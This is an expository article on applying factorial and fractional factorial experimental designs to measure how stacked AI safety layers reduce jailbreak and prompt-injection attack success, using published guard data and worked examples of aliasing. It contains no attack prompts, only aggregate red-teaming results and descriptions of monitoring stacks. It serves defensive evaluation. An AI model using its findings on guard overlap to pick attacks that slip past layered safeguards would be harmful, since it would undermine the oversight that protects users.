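# Fractional factorial and screening designs for testing stacked AI safety layers

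## Safety layers, configurations and the effects of a layer

Companies that deploy AI systems rarely rely on a single safeguard. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs, have a second model read its answers, and monitor what it does afterwards. Measuring what each safeguard contributes requires attacking the system with some of them on and others off. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment, and they have about a century of theory on how to run one.

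The theory comes from agricultural research. Researchers at the Rothamsted station in England combined several treatments in one field trial in the nineteenth century, and in 1926 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued against the common advice to vary only one factor at a time. Varying several factors together gives more information from the same number of plots, and it can also show that one factor's effect depends on another. A full factorial experiment runs every combination, so the number of runs doubles with each added two-level factor. Statisticians therefore developed fractional factorial designs, which run a chosen part of the combinations, and screening designs, which run a very small part to find the few factors that matter. Both need fewer runs because they assume that certain dependences between factors are small enough to ignore.

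How useful the designs are for testing AI safeguards depends on whether the safeguards meet that assumption. To judge whether they do, we need to know what the "effect" of a safeguard is, which is easiest to see in a case so small that someone has already tested every combination.

### Layers and stacks

A safety layer is one protective component that a tester can switch on or off. It might be an input filter, a safety prompt (standing instructions about what to refuse) or an output classifier that blocks a finished answer if it looks harmful. The layers deployed together around a model make up a stack. Layers are stacked because an attack that gets through one may still fail at another, an idea engineers call defense in depth.

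OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts the company's protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment is training meant to make the model behave well even where nothing external restrains it. Sandboxing confines the model to a closed computing environment, with restricted privileges, virtual machines and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Blocking safeguards stop a harmful request, answer or action. Monitoring systems scan the model's reasoning and actions and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

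How much OpenAI relies on each safety layer changes over a model's life. During training, when nobody can yet count on the model's alignment, the company depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls matter more as the model reaches employees and then the public. At each stage the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient, which a developer can answer without knowing what any single layer adds.

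The number of layers depends on where one draws the lines. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring as a stack of its own. Probes read the model's internal activations, a second model reviews its behavior, an investigative agent looks closer, and an automated investigation follows, with people responding at the end. OpenAI has four layers if monitoring counts as one, and seven if its four automated stages are counted separately. Some layers also can't simply be switched off. A model without its alignment training is really a different model, so testers have to decide what "off" means before the test begins.

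### Configurations, and the price of attacking one

A configuration, which statisticians also call a cell or a run, is one choice of which layers are on and which are off. Each new layer doubles the number of configurations, because it can be on or off in every existing one, so k layers have 2^k configurations. Three layers have 8, eight have 256 and ten have 1,024. Counting the four stages of OpenAI's monitoring as separate layers would raise the number from 16 to 128, even though the system itself would not change.

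For each configuration, the tester usually measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful result. A goal is something the system should refuse, and a judge, often another language model, determines whether the answer fulfils it.

An attack's success rate can be calculated in several ways because attackers can try again. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a study of defenses against prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, describe three methods in use. Some researchers average over all attempts. Others count an attacker's goal as achieved if any one of N attempts succeeds, or if any one of several variants of the attack succeeds. A goal on which one attempt in ten works contributes 10 percent under averaging and 100 percent if a single success is enough. Luo and Han set a maximum number of queries per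 goal and count the goal as achieved if any attempt within that budget succeeds. With a budget of fifteen queries, an attack with one variant gets fifteen tries, and an attack with five variants gets three tries with each.

The budgets also determine how many queries it takes to test a configuration. To compare defenses, Luo and Han used five attacks, with budgets of 15, 15, 5, 36 and 80 queries per goal, or 151 in total. With 100 goals and two target models, that makes at most 30,200 queries per configuration. At that rate, a full factorial takes about 242,000 queries for three layers, 7.7 million for eight and 31 million for ten. These counts exclude the computation for the guards and the judge. The whole study, which also measured how much the defenses degrade ordinary answers, used about 2,200 GPU-hours. The 15 defenses it covered have 32,768 possible subsets. After some preliminary sifting,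 it reported attack results for 33 configurations within single stages of the pipeline and for a selection that combined stages.

An output guard that only passes or blocks answers does not change them, so a tester can store the model's answers once and score every combination of such guards on the stored set. This shortcut stops working when a layer rewrites the prompt or alters the model, or when the attacker reacts to a refusal by trying something else.

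In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic faced the same growth in the number of configurations with a milder kind of layer, guardrails written as instructions in a prompt. The tasks were judging résumés and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Testing every combination of N guardrails on R records takes 2^N × R queries. To reduce this number, they propose querying the model on a sample of the combinations and training a small neural network to predict its output on the rest. They also randomized the order of the guardrails, because early experiments showed that it could change the output. A complete description of a configuration may therefore need to include the order of its layers as well as which ones are on.

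### Testing one layer at a time

Because each test is expensive, developers measure only a handful of configurations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, they test mitigations both individually and as an integrated system. Individual tests locate a component's own weaknesses more precisely, find problems earlier and make it clearer what to fix. But for a stack of ten layers, testing each layer alone and then the complete stack covers only 11 of the 1,024 possible configurations.

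Some published figures are only for complete configurations. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, is about attackers who use a model's outputs to train their own model without permission. In one test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model is supposed to keep hidden. Their average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. But the model and the safeguards changed together, and the company's approach combines model training, classifiers and protections at the programming interface. We cannot tell from these two figures which of these caused the drop, or whether one alone would have been enough.

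Researchers who do try to assign credit mostly do it piece by piece. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, put together a sample of 19 layered defenses against prompt injection, the smuggling of hostile instructions into text that a model reads. For 16 of the 19, the designers measured contributions by removing or isolating components. Some ran each layer alone, some took one layer at a time out of the complete system, and some added the layers one after another and noted the improvement at each step. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş list just one defense whose designers tested all subsets of its layers. (That may slightly undercount full factorials. A defense with only two parts needs no more than each part alone, both together and neither.)

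*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested four small servers that imitate a chatbot application. The first had no defenses. The second had only a refusal filter, which matched requests against eight known jailbreak patterns. The third had only budget controls: a cap on response length, a single permitted model and a limit of five requests per second. The fourth had the refusal filter and budget controls, plus authentication on its list of tools and a scrubber that removes credentials from text. A scanner sent 17 attack probes to each server, covering five categories from a standard list of security risks for language-model applications, and counted every piece of evidence of a vulnerability. It counted 40 with no defenses, 25 with the refusal filter, 6 with the budget controls and 0 with the full stack. Ten repetitions gave identical counts.

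Of the 40 findings, the refusal filter alone removed 15 and the budget controls alone removed 34. The budget controls removed all 15 that the filter did, even though they don't detect jailbreaks. They did so because the scanner sent its probes in quick succession, and the server's rate limit rejected any that arrived too fast, regardless of content. When Maiorano sent a different, larger set of prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, the budget-only server blocked none of them.

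The experiment did not test a server with only the refusal filter and the budget controls. The counts per category suggest that such a server would have 6 findings, in which case the filter, which removes 15 findings on its own, would remove none once the budget controls are in place. This remains a guess, because the full stack, which had zero findings, also included two further controls. Maiorano acknowledges that the design does not separate interactions from additive effects and that a full factorial would. For larger numbers of defenses, Maiorano names fractional factorial designs and Plackett–Burman designs, a family of very small screening designs, as the obvious follow-up.

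An untested configuration can perform much better than tests of its individual changes would suggest. Engineers at the bearing maker SKF tested a changed heat treatment and a changed fit between the balls and the outer ring. Relative bearing life was 18 with neither change, 21 with the heat treatment, 23 with the new fit, and 106 with both. Either change alone would have looked barely worth making. Manufacturers had made bearings like these for decades before anyone found this out, plausibly because engineers had always changed one thing at a time.

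### Simple effects, main effects and interactions

Let y be the result measured in a configuration. For safety layers, y is the residual, defined as the attack success rate in that configuration as a percentage of the undefended rate. If an attack succeeds on 90 percent of goals without defenses and on 18 percent with them, the residual is 20. The undefended model has a residual of 100 by definition.

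A **simple effect** is the change from switching one layer on while all the others stay at stated settings:

simple effect of A = y(A on, others fixed) − y(A off, others fixed)

A negative effect means that fewer attacks succeed when the layer is on. With k layers, each layer has one simple effect for every combination of the other layers' settings, or 2^(k−1) simple effects per layer. That is four with three layers and 512 with ten.

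The **main effect** of a layer is the average of its simple effects over all settings of the other layers. Equivalently:

main effect of A = (mean of y over configurations with A on) − (mean of y over configurations with A off)

An **interaction** is the extent to which one layer's effect depends on whether another is on. By the usual convention it is half the difference:

AB = ½ × [(effect of A with B on) − (effect of A with B off)]

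If there are layers besides A and B, both effects of A in this formula are averages over those layers' settings. Swapping A and B gives the same number. The three-layer interaction ABC is defined similarly, as half the difference between the AB interaction with C on and the AB interaction with C off.

For the bearings, heat treatment adds 3 with the old fit and 83 with the new one. Its main effect is 43, and the interaction is ½ × (83 − 3) = 40, almost as large as the main effect. When the interaction is zero, a layer has the same effect in every configuration, so testing it alone is enough. One-at-a-time testing provides no evidence on whether the interaction is zero.

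Calculation becomes mechanical with a simple code. Write −1 for a layer that is off and +1 for a layer that is on. The sign of an interaction in any configuration is then the product of the signs of its layers, so AB is +1 when A and B are both on or both off, and −1 otherwise. Every effect, main or interaction, follows from the same recipe:

effect = [sum over all configurations of (sign × y)] ÷ 2^(k−1)

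The recipe also runs backwards. With x_A, x_B and so on for the signs, the result in any configuration of three layers is

y = mean + ½ × (A·x_A + B·x_B + C·x_C + AB·x_A·x_B + AC·x_A·x_C + BC·x_B·x_C + ABC·x_A·x_B·x_C)

The eight results yield one mean and seven effects, from which we can recover the results exactly. Each effect is calculated from all eight runs. Comparing one layer alone with no layers uses only two of them, which is the inefficiency Fisher objected to.

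### Three output guards, tested in full

Luo and Han measured every combination of three output guards: Llama Guard 3 (A), WildGuard (B) and YuFeng-XGuard-Reason (C). Each guard is a language model of seven or eight billion parameters that reads a prompt together with the answer and rejects the pair if it looks harmful. A rejection by any active guard blocks the answer. Luo and Han published the average reduction in attack success for all seven combinations with at least one guard on, and subtracting each reduction from 100 gives the residual.

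| Guards on | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 100 |
| A | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 33.0 |
| B | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 29.2 |
| C | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 84.2 |
| A, B | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 16.3 |
| A, C | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 29.5 |
| B, C | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 25.4 |
| A, B, C | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 15.4 |
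| **Effect** | −36.2 | −40.1 | −6.0 | +24.7 | +3.8 | +3.7 | −2.4 | |

The AB column, for example, can be checked by hand. The four residuals with a plus sign (none, C, AB and ABC) add up to 215.9, and the four with a minus sign add up to 117.1. The difference is 98.8, and dividing it by four gives 24.7.

The main effects look sensible, with A and B strong guards of about equal value and C a weak one. The interaction between A and B is more worrying for a tester. At +24.7, it is four times the size of C's main effect and more than half the size of A's or B's. A positive interaction between two layers that each reduce attack success means that they catch many of the same attacks. If Llama Guard has already blocked an answer, WildGuard cannot reduce attack success any further. Some overlap was almost unavoidable here, because A alone removes 67.0 points and B alone removes 70.8, and the remaining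 attack success cannot drop below zero.

The simple effects, one for each setting of the other two guards, show what this does to the averages.

| Guard | Alone | Beside A | Beside B | Beside C | Beside both others | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −67.0 | | −12.9 | −54.7 | −10.0 | −36.2 |
| B | −70.8 | −16.7 | | −58.8 | −14.1 | −40.1 |
| C | −15.8 | −3.5 | −3.8 | | −0.9 | −6.0 |

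Llama Guard (A) has an effect of −55 to −67 points without WildGuard (B) and −10 to −13 points with it. A's main effect of −36.2 averages over both groups and falls between them, so it does not describe A in any configuration. An operator who already runs WildGuard should expect adding Llama Guard to have about a third of the main effect.

The decline is even steeper for C, which reduces the residual by 15.8 points alone, 3.5 beside A, 3.8 beside B, and 0.9 beside both. C therefore adds almost nothing to the full stack, although its solo performance suggests a modest but useful guard. It also requires another eight-billion-parameter model, and in Luo and Han's measurements, adding it to the other two increased the loss in answer quality from 7.4 to 8.0 percent.

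The same eight numbers show how much the usual one-at-a-time methods can disagree. Running each guard alone credits the three with 67.0, 70.8 and 15.8 points, a total of 153.6, although all three together remove only 84.6. Removing each guard from the full stack instead gives credits of 10.0, 14.1 and 0.9, a total of 25.0, which leaves most of the 84.6 points uncredited. Adding the guards one after another gives credits with the right sum, but they depend on the order. Llama Guard gets 67.0 if it is added first, 54.7 if it follows only C and 12.9 if it follows only B. Each guard's credit is a correct simple effect for one particular set of other guards, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the guard's overall worth.

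Main effects alone can also give a wrong forecast for the full stack. If a tester knew the three main effects and the overall mean of 41.6, and assumed the interactions were zero, the forecast residual would be 41.6 − ½ × (36.2 + 40.1 + 6.0), or about 0.5. The measured residual is 15.4, thirty times as much. This error is dangerous because ignoring the overlap between layers makes the stack look almost impenetrable.

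The 24.7-point interaction is too large to be sampling noise, because each residual rests on about a thousand outcomes (100 goals, five attacks and two models). C's last 0.9 points amount to about nine of those outcomes, and a rerun with fresh answers could easily erase them.

Averaging over attacks hides more than the sampling does. A residual of 15.4 could mean that every attack keeps about 15 percent of its strength, or that four attacks fail completely and the fifth keeps 77 percent. The interactions are also averages over attacks, so two guards that overlap heavily on one attack may complement each other on another. Five is also a small number of attacks. Luo and Han chose them for their success against undefended models, and note that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense.

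Both target models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, are old. Luo and Han chose them partly because they were weak. Without guards, each of the five attacks succeeded on 91 to 100 percent of goals, which left plenty of room to measure a guard's effect. In pilot runs against the strongest commercial models, attack success was already near zero, so there was little to measure. In a later check on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, three recommended combinations reduced attack success by 84.8 to 100 percent. This is encouraging for those combinations, but it doesn't show whether the overlap between guards stays the same, because nobody ran the eight configurations again.

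All three layers here check finished answers for harm, which is roughly the case where one would expect the most overlap. Layers of different kinds might interact less, or in the opposite direction. Luo and Han treated the stages of the pipeline as independent when they combined defenses across them, but conceded that a layer that rewrites the prompt may change what an output guard receives.

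## Aliasing: what is lost when only half the configurations are run

The full experiment on three output guards took eight configurations. A tester who can run only four has to decide which four to run and what information to give up. David Finney's *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements* (1943, though Finney later cited it as 1945) gives a systematic method for choosing them. The four chosen configurations are a half fraction of the full factorial. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (Finney, 1946) explains that every main effect and every interaction then has one or more aliases, and the experiment cannot show which effect in a set of aliases caused a difference in the results.

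### Building a half fraction

A full factorial in two layers, A and B, takes four runs. To fit a third layer, C, into the same four runs, the tester gives it the AB interaction's column of signs. The equation C = AB is the **generator** of the design. It means C is on when A and B are both on or both off, and off when only one of them is on.

| A | B | C = AB | Guards on | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
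| − | − | + | C | 84.2 |
| + | − | − | A | 33.0 |
| − | + | − | B | 29.2 |
| + | + | + | A, B, C | 15.4 |

Columns multiply sign by sign, so any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives I = ABC, the **defining relation**. In the table, the product of the signs of A, B and C is plus in every row.

To find each effect's alias, the tester multiplies the defining relation by that effect. Multiplying by A gives A = BC, because the two As cancel. Multiplying by B gives B = AC, and by C gives back C = AB. This list is the design's **alias structure**. Each layer's main effect has the same column as the interaction between the other two layers. The three-layer interaction ABC has the same column as I, so its sign never changes and the tester cannot estimate it.

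The generator C = −AB selects the other four configurations: no guards, A with B, A with C, and B with C. Its defining relation is I = −ABC, and the aliases are the same except for a minus sign (A = −BC and so on).

To see what a shared column does to an estimate, take the formula that gives any three-layer result from the mean and the seven effects. In the half with I = +ABC, x_C equals x_A·x_B, so x_A·x_C equals x_B, and x_B·x_C equals x_A. Substituting these leaves

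y = (mean + ½ × ABC) + ½ × (A + BC)·x_A + ½ × (B + AC)·x_B + ½ × (C + AB)·x_C

The four runs give only four sums of the eight unknowns. In the half with I = −ABC, the plus signs inside the brackets become minus signs. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the number an experimenter calculates for the third factor is that factor's effect plus the interaction of the other two. If the interaction is negligible, the number is still a good estimate of the factor's effect, but the four runs can't show whether it is negligible.

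### The three guards in halves

With four runs, an effect is the signed sum of the results divided by two. In the half with I = +ABC, the estimate for C, the guard YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, is

(84.2 + 15.4 − 33.0 − 29.2) ÷ 2 = +18.7

Taken at face value, switching this guard on raises attack success by almost 19 points. The half with I = −ABC gives

(29.5 + 25.4 − 100 − 16.3) ÷ 2 = −30.7

which would make it a strong guard. The full factorial gives −6.0.

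| Guard | Full factorial | Half with I = +ABC | Half with I = −ABC | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Llama Guard 3) | −36.2 | −32.5 | −39.8 | BC = +3.7 |
| B (WildGuard) | −40.1 | −36.3 | −43.9 | AC = +3.8 |
| C (YuFeng-XGuard-Reason) | −6.0 | +18.7 | −30.7 | AB = +24.7 |

The errors for C are +24.7 and −24.7 because its estimate includes the AB interaction, added in one half and subtracted in the other. The estimates for A and B are nearly right in both halves because their aliases are small. The guard's simple effects range from −0.9 to −15.8, and both estimates for C lie well outside that range, so neither matches the guard's effect in any configuration.

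The runs show where the error comes from. With I = +ABC, the two runs without C are Llama Guard alone and WildGuard alone, which both do well, while one of the two runs with C is C alone, which does badly. With I = −ABC, both runs with C include a strong guard, while one of the two runs without C has no guards. Any two runs in the same half differ in exactly two layers, so no pair shows what happens when the tester switches on C and changes nothing else. The tester relies on the other changes cancelling out, which happens only if A and B don't interact.

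The size of the error also depends on the attack, even with the same guards. Luo and Han give success rates for each attack, so we can repeat the calculation for each one. Llama Guard barely works against SequentialBreak, which still succeeds on 97 percent of goals, so Llama Guard's overlap with WildGuard is small there. The two halves give estimates of −2.5 and +0.8 for C's effect, close to the true −0.9. Against Adaptive, where both guards work well, the estimates are +25.3 and −43.3, and the true effect is −9.0. A tester who has run only one half cannot tell which attacks its estimates are accurate for.

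### Why more attempts do not help

A tester who distrusts the +18.7 might attack the same four configurations again with many more attempts. If the thousand or so outcomes behind each residual were independent, the standard error of C's estimate would be about 1.3 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 16 to 21. With a hundred times as many outcomes, the interval would be about 18.4 to 19.0. Both intervals exclude the true value, −6.0, so the extra attempts would only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

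In symbols,

estimate for C = C + AB + random error

More attempts shrink the random error, which varies between repetitions and averages out, but they don't reduce the bias from AB, which is the same in every repetition. Changing which configurations are run can remove that bias. The simplest way is to run the other half and average the estimates from the two halves, +18.7 and −30.7, which gives −6.0.

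With three layers, attacking all eight configurations with 50 goals each takes as many queries as attacking four with 100 goals each. Running all eight removes the bias from aliasing, and the random error in a main effect stays about the same because each effect is estimated from twice as many configurations. Running only a fraction is useful when each configuration takes a lot of time or money to set up, such as when a model must be retrained or a new server installed, or when the tester is unwilling to make fewer attempts per configuration.

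*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) gives an example from AI development in which each configuration does require its own expensive training run. Sengupta tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model, labelled G, M, S, E and H. He trained 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen using I = GMSEH, and trained each one twice from different random seeds. The 15 contrasts estimated from each seed had a correlation of 0.996 between seeds. The estimated interaction between M and H, measured in the model's prediction loss, was +0.0106 with one seed and +0.0139 with the other, several times what random variation would produce.

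But MH shares its column with the three-way interaction GSE. The second round of training confirmed that an effect in that column is real, but not whether it comes from MH or GSE. Sengupta also warns that a contrast near zero may be the sum of two large effects with opposite signs. In the guard example, an AB interaction of +6.0 would have cancelled C's effect in the half with I = +ABC. The guard would then have appeared to do nothing, and repeating the same runs would not have revealed the error.

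### Overlapping layers and bundled controls

Aliasing results from the choice of runs, but it is easy to confuse with correlated failures, where two layers miss the same attacks. Correlation is a property of the layers and exists whether or not anyone runs an experiment. In a full factorial, the overlap between Llama Guard and WildGuard is estimated as their interaction, but in a half fraction it is included in the estimated effect of a third guard that plays no part in the overlap.

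Independent failures don't make a half fraction safe when the result is a percentage. If Llama Guard and WildGuard failed independently, together they would leave 33.0 percent of 29.2, or 9.6, instead of the measured 16.3. With C off, their interaction would then be 23.7, compared with the actual 27.1, so most of it would remain. On a logarithmic scale, independent layers would show no interaction.

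Changing two controls at once also makes their effects hard to separate. In Maiorano's experiment, the six findings that survived the budget controls concerned lists of tools that anyone could read without logging in. They disappeared only on the fully defended server, which added authentication and the credential scrubber in the same step. Authentication is almost certainly responsible, since it is the control that protects the list, but the counts alone would fit the scrubber equally well.

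Statisticians often call both problems confounding, and NIST treats the word as a synonym for aliasing, but the two problems differ greatly in practice. Authentication and the scrubber were on together or off together on all four servers, so the data cannot separate their main effects even if every interaction is zero. In a half fraction like the one for the guards, the main effects can be separated from one another, and the tester can list every alias before the first run.

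Even a well-chosen design can't fully separate the effects of layers that share parts. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports an experiment on four optional components of a coding agent. Two of the components used the same program to check files, so the measured effect of one partly included work that the other also did. A safety stack could have the same problem. For example, WildGuard can screen both prompts and finished answers, so a tester who treats those two uses as separate layers is partly testing one model twice.

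### Would a tester notice?

Any active guard can block an answer, so adding one cannot let more attacks through except by chance. An estimate that guard C helps attackers by 18.7 points is therefore implausible, but it is still useful. If C's effect is zero or negative and C + AB is +18.7, then AB must be at least +18.7, which means the other two guards overlap strongly.

This reasoning doesn't work for every layer. One of the defenses Luo and Han tested puts ten examples of refusals before the user's prompt. With it on, the success rate of one attack on the model Vicuna rose from 94 to 98 percent, and the rate of another rose from 91 to 97 percent. The test used 100 goals, so these increases might be due to chance. Still, a layer that rewrites the prompt can plausibly make attacks more successful, so a positive effect for such a layer would not prove that the estimate was wrong.

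The −30.7 estimate is more dangerous because it makes the third layer look more protective than it is. In the half of the configurations that produces it, the positive interaction between two overlapping layers is subtracted from the third layer's effect. A tester would also more naturally choose this half, because it includes the undefended system, which the tester has to attack anyway to calculate the residuals.

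The same thing happens in two more complete sets of eight configurations in Luo and Han's results. The first set uses three input guards: a perplexity filter, which rejects text with statistically unusual wording, and the classifiers Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The layers in the second set are a pair of input guards, a safety prompt called Self-Reminder, and a pair of output guards, with each pair counted as one layer. The table gives the effect of the weakest layer in each set.

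| Weakest layer | Full factorial | Half without the undefended run | Half with the undefended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | −6.0 | +18.7 | −30.7 |
| Perplexity filter | −11.5 | +8.9 | −31.9 |
| Self-Reminder prompt | −5.9 | +25.6 | −37.4 |

In the half that includes the undefended run, the estimated effect is −37.4 points for Self-Reminder, −48.3 for the input guards and −46.4 for the output guards. A tester who ran only this half would conclude that all three layers are worth having. In the full factorial, the effect is about −43 points for each guard and about −6 for Self-Reminder, and adding Self-Reminder to the other two lowers the residual only from 5.4 to 3.3. The weakest layer's estimate is the most distorted because it is aliased with the interaction between the two strongest layers, which is the largest interaction in all three sets.

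There is a cheap check. If the tester assumes that the interactions are zero and uses the half with the undefended run to forecast the residual for all three output guards together, the answer is

42.8 − ½ × (39.8 + 43.9 + 30.7) = −14.4

An attack's success rate can't be negative, so the assumption must be wrong. The other two sets also fail this check. But a tester who only wants to rank the layers has no reason to calculate the forecast, and the failed check does not show which interaction caused the failure.

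With weaker layers, even this warning disappears. Suppose that A and B each stop 40 percent of attacks, C stops 10 percent, and all three fail independently. C's main effect is −6.4 points. The half with the undefended run gives −14.0, more than twice as much, and predicts that 22 percent of attacks will get through the full stack, when 32.4 percent actually do. The other half gives +1.2. Most testers would read that as no effect and might remove the layer to save its running cost. All of these numbers look reasonable, and the interaction behind the errors is only 7.6 points.

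### Choosing less harmful aliases

With three layers, any half fraction that keeps the main effects separate aliases each of them with a two-layer interaction, so choosing a different generator doesn't avoid the problem. A fourth layer makes a better design possible. With Maiorano's controls labeled A (refusal filter), B (budget controls), C (authentication) and D (scrubber), the generator D = ABC gives the defining relation I = ABCD and eight servers. One server has no controls, six have two controls each, and one has all four.

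Multiplying through gives A = BCD, and each of the other main effects is likewise aliased only with a three-layer interaction. The two-layer interactions are aliased in pairs: AB = CD, AC = BD and AD = BC. Maiorano's counts do not show whether the refusal filter adds anything once the budget controls are on, which depends on AB. Its alias CD is the interaction between authentication and scrubbing. Authentication protects the tool list and the scrubber edits text, so it is reasonable to assume that they hardly affect each other, although the design cannot test this. If the assumption holds, the combined estimate is close to AB alone.

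*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used this design for its four components, running eight of the sixteen combinations. The main effects suggested that a combination of three components would be best, but it was not among the eight, so the researchers ran it as well. In the three-guard data, a tester who believed the +18.7 would remove C and deploy A with B, which is also missing from that half. In Sengupta's experiment, one change, G, had almost no effect on average, but the model with the other four changes and without G was never trained, so the results do not show whether removing G from the complete model would help.

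Finney judged fractions to be of little use for fewer than five factors. With five or more, the tester can choose a fraction that aliases main effects and two-factor interactions only with higher-order interactions, which Finney thought could often be ignored. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features of audit* describes a trial of reports that give health workers feedback on their performance. The researchers varied six features of the reports and ran 32 of the 64 combinations, with I = ABCDEF. Each main effect was aliased with a five-way interaction, and each two-way interaction with a four-way one. The researchers would have misjudged a feature as badly as a tester misjudges guard C from the half fractions only if there were a large interaction among all five of the other features.

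## Resolution: how many runs it takes to separate which effects

How badly a fraction aliases its main effects depends on the length of the words in its defining relation, such as ABC for the guards' halves and ABCDEF for the audit trial. In *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, Box and Hunter (1961) used this to grade designs by **resolution**, the number of letters in the shortest word of the defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. The guards' halves have resolution III and the audit trial has resolution VI.

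### What each resolution leaves aliased

Box and Hunter's rule is that in a design of resolution R, no effect involving p factors is aliased with one involving fewer than R − p factors. This follows from the multiplication that produces aliases. Multiplying a four-letter word by a main effect leaves three letters (ABCD × A = BCD), and multiplying it by a two-layer interaction leaves two (ABCD × AB = CD). Longer words leave more letters, so the shortest word determines the worst aliasing.

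| Resolution | Main effects | Two-layer interactions |
|---|---|---|
| III | Clear of each other, but aliased with two-layer interactions | Aliased with main effects, and in larger designs with each other |
| IV | Clear of each other and of two-layer interactions, but aliased with three-layer interactions | Clear of main effects, but aliased with each other |
| V | Clear of each other and of two- and three-layer interactions | Clear of main effects and of each other, but aliased with three-layer interactions |

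Box and Hunter illustrate the step from resolution III to IV with a new chemical plant that was filtering its product too slowly. Engineers tested seven possible causes in eight runs at resolution III. Three changes seemed to shorten filtration: adding caustic soda more slowly (by 22.8 minutes), raising the temperature (by 16.6) and using well water (by 10.9). They then did eight more runs with every setting reversed, which brought the experiment to resolution IV. The estimated benefit of a higher temperature fell to 0.4 minutes. The other 16.2 minutes came from interactions between other factors, which the first eight runs could not separate from the effect of temperature.

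### Four layers in eight runs

The smallest resolution IV design tests four layers in eight runs, using the generator D = ABC. No published experiment has measured all 16 configurations of the three guards and a fourth layer, so we extend the guard data with an invented layer D. We assume D stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whichever guards are on. The residual is 100 with no layers, 16.5 with A and D, 14.6 with B and D, 42.1 with C and D, 16.3 with A and B, 29.5 with A and C, 25.4 with B and C, and 7.7 with all four.

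These eight residuals yield eight estimates, each a sum of two quantities. The last two columns give the true values, calculated from all 16 configurations.

| What the eight runs estimate | Estimate | True value of first term | True value of second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + ½ × ABCD | 31.5 | 31.2 | 0.3 |
| A + BCD | −28.0 | −27.1 | −0.9 |
| B + ACD | −31.0 | −30.1 | −1.0 |
| C + ABD | −10.7 | −4.5 | −6.2 |
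| D + ABC | −22.6 | −20.8 | −1.8 |
| AB + CD | +20.0 | +18.5 | +1.5 |
| AC + BD | +12.9 | +2.9 | +10.0 |
| AD + BC | +11.8 | +9.0 | +2.7 |

(Some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The main-effect estimates are much more accurate than they were at resolution III. Those for A, B and D are within two points of their true values, and all four layers are ranked correctly. The weak guard C no longer seems to help attackers or to be as effective as the strong guards, as it did in the two halves of the three-layer experiment.

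But C's estimated effect is still more than twice the true one, because of the three-layer interaction ABD. Llama Guard (A) and WildGuard (B) overlap by 24.7 points when D is off and by half as much when D is on, because D has already stopped half of the attacks they would both have caught. Half of that change is −6.2 points, which the design adds to C's estimate. The opposite half fraction subtracts it and gives C an effect of +1.7. We should expect a three-layer interaction like this whenever two strong layers overlap and a third reduces the number of attacks left to stop. The interaction can be larger than a weak layer's effect, though it matters little for a strong layer's estimate.

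The eight estimates also use up all eight runs. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, points out that this leaves no error term, and that an experimenter can get one by leaving out the interactions, which frees three runs' worth of information to estimate the error. This would work badly for the layers above, because the "error" would consist entirely of real interactions of 12 to 20 points. It is better for a red-teamer to estimate the random error from the variation among the many attempts on each configuration, which requires no assumptions about interactions.

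### Run sizes for five to eleven layers

The table gives the smallest standard fraction that reaches at least the stated resolution. A standard fraction here is one built from generators, and its number of runs is always a power of two. The sizes come from the catalogue in *Process Improvement*, a chapter of NIST's engineering handbook. NIST's *Tabulated Designs*, a list of files for its statistics software, gives the same size for every design that appears in both.

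| Layers | Resolution III | Resolution IV | Resolution V | Full factorial | Mean, main effects and pairs to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 29 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 37 |
| 10 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 11 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 | 67 |

Some designs have a higher resolution than their column requires. The 16-run design for five layers has resolution V, and the 16-run design for eight layers has resolution IV. With seven layers, 32 runs reach only resolution IV, and the next size up, 64 runs, reaches resolution VII.

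At Luo and Han's rate of 30,200 queries per configuration, testing ten layers would take about 480,000 queries at resolution III, 970,000 at resolution IV and 3.9 million at resolution V, compared with 31 million for the full factorial. Resolution IV needs 32 runs for ten layers, and the same number is enough for up to 16.

Resolution V designs need so many runs because each pair of layers has its own interaction. Ten layers form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. Adding the ten main effects and the mean gives 56 unknowns, even if every interaction among three or more layers is zero. Each configuration gives one equation relating its result to these unknowns. With fewer than 56 different configurations, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many sets of values fit the results perfectly.

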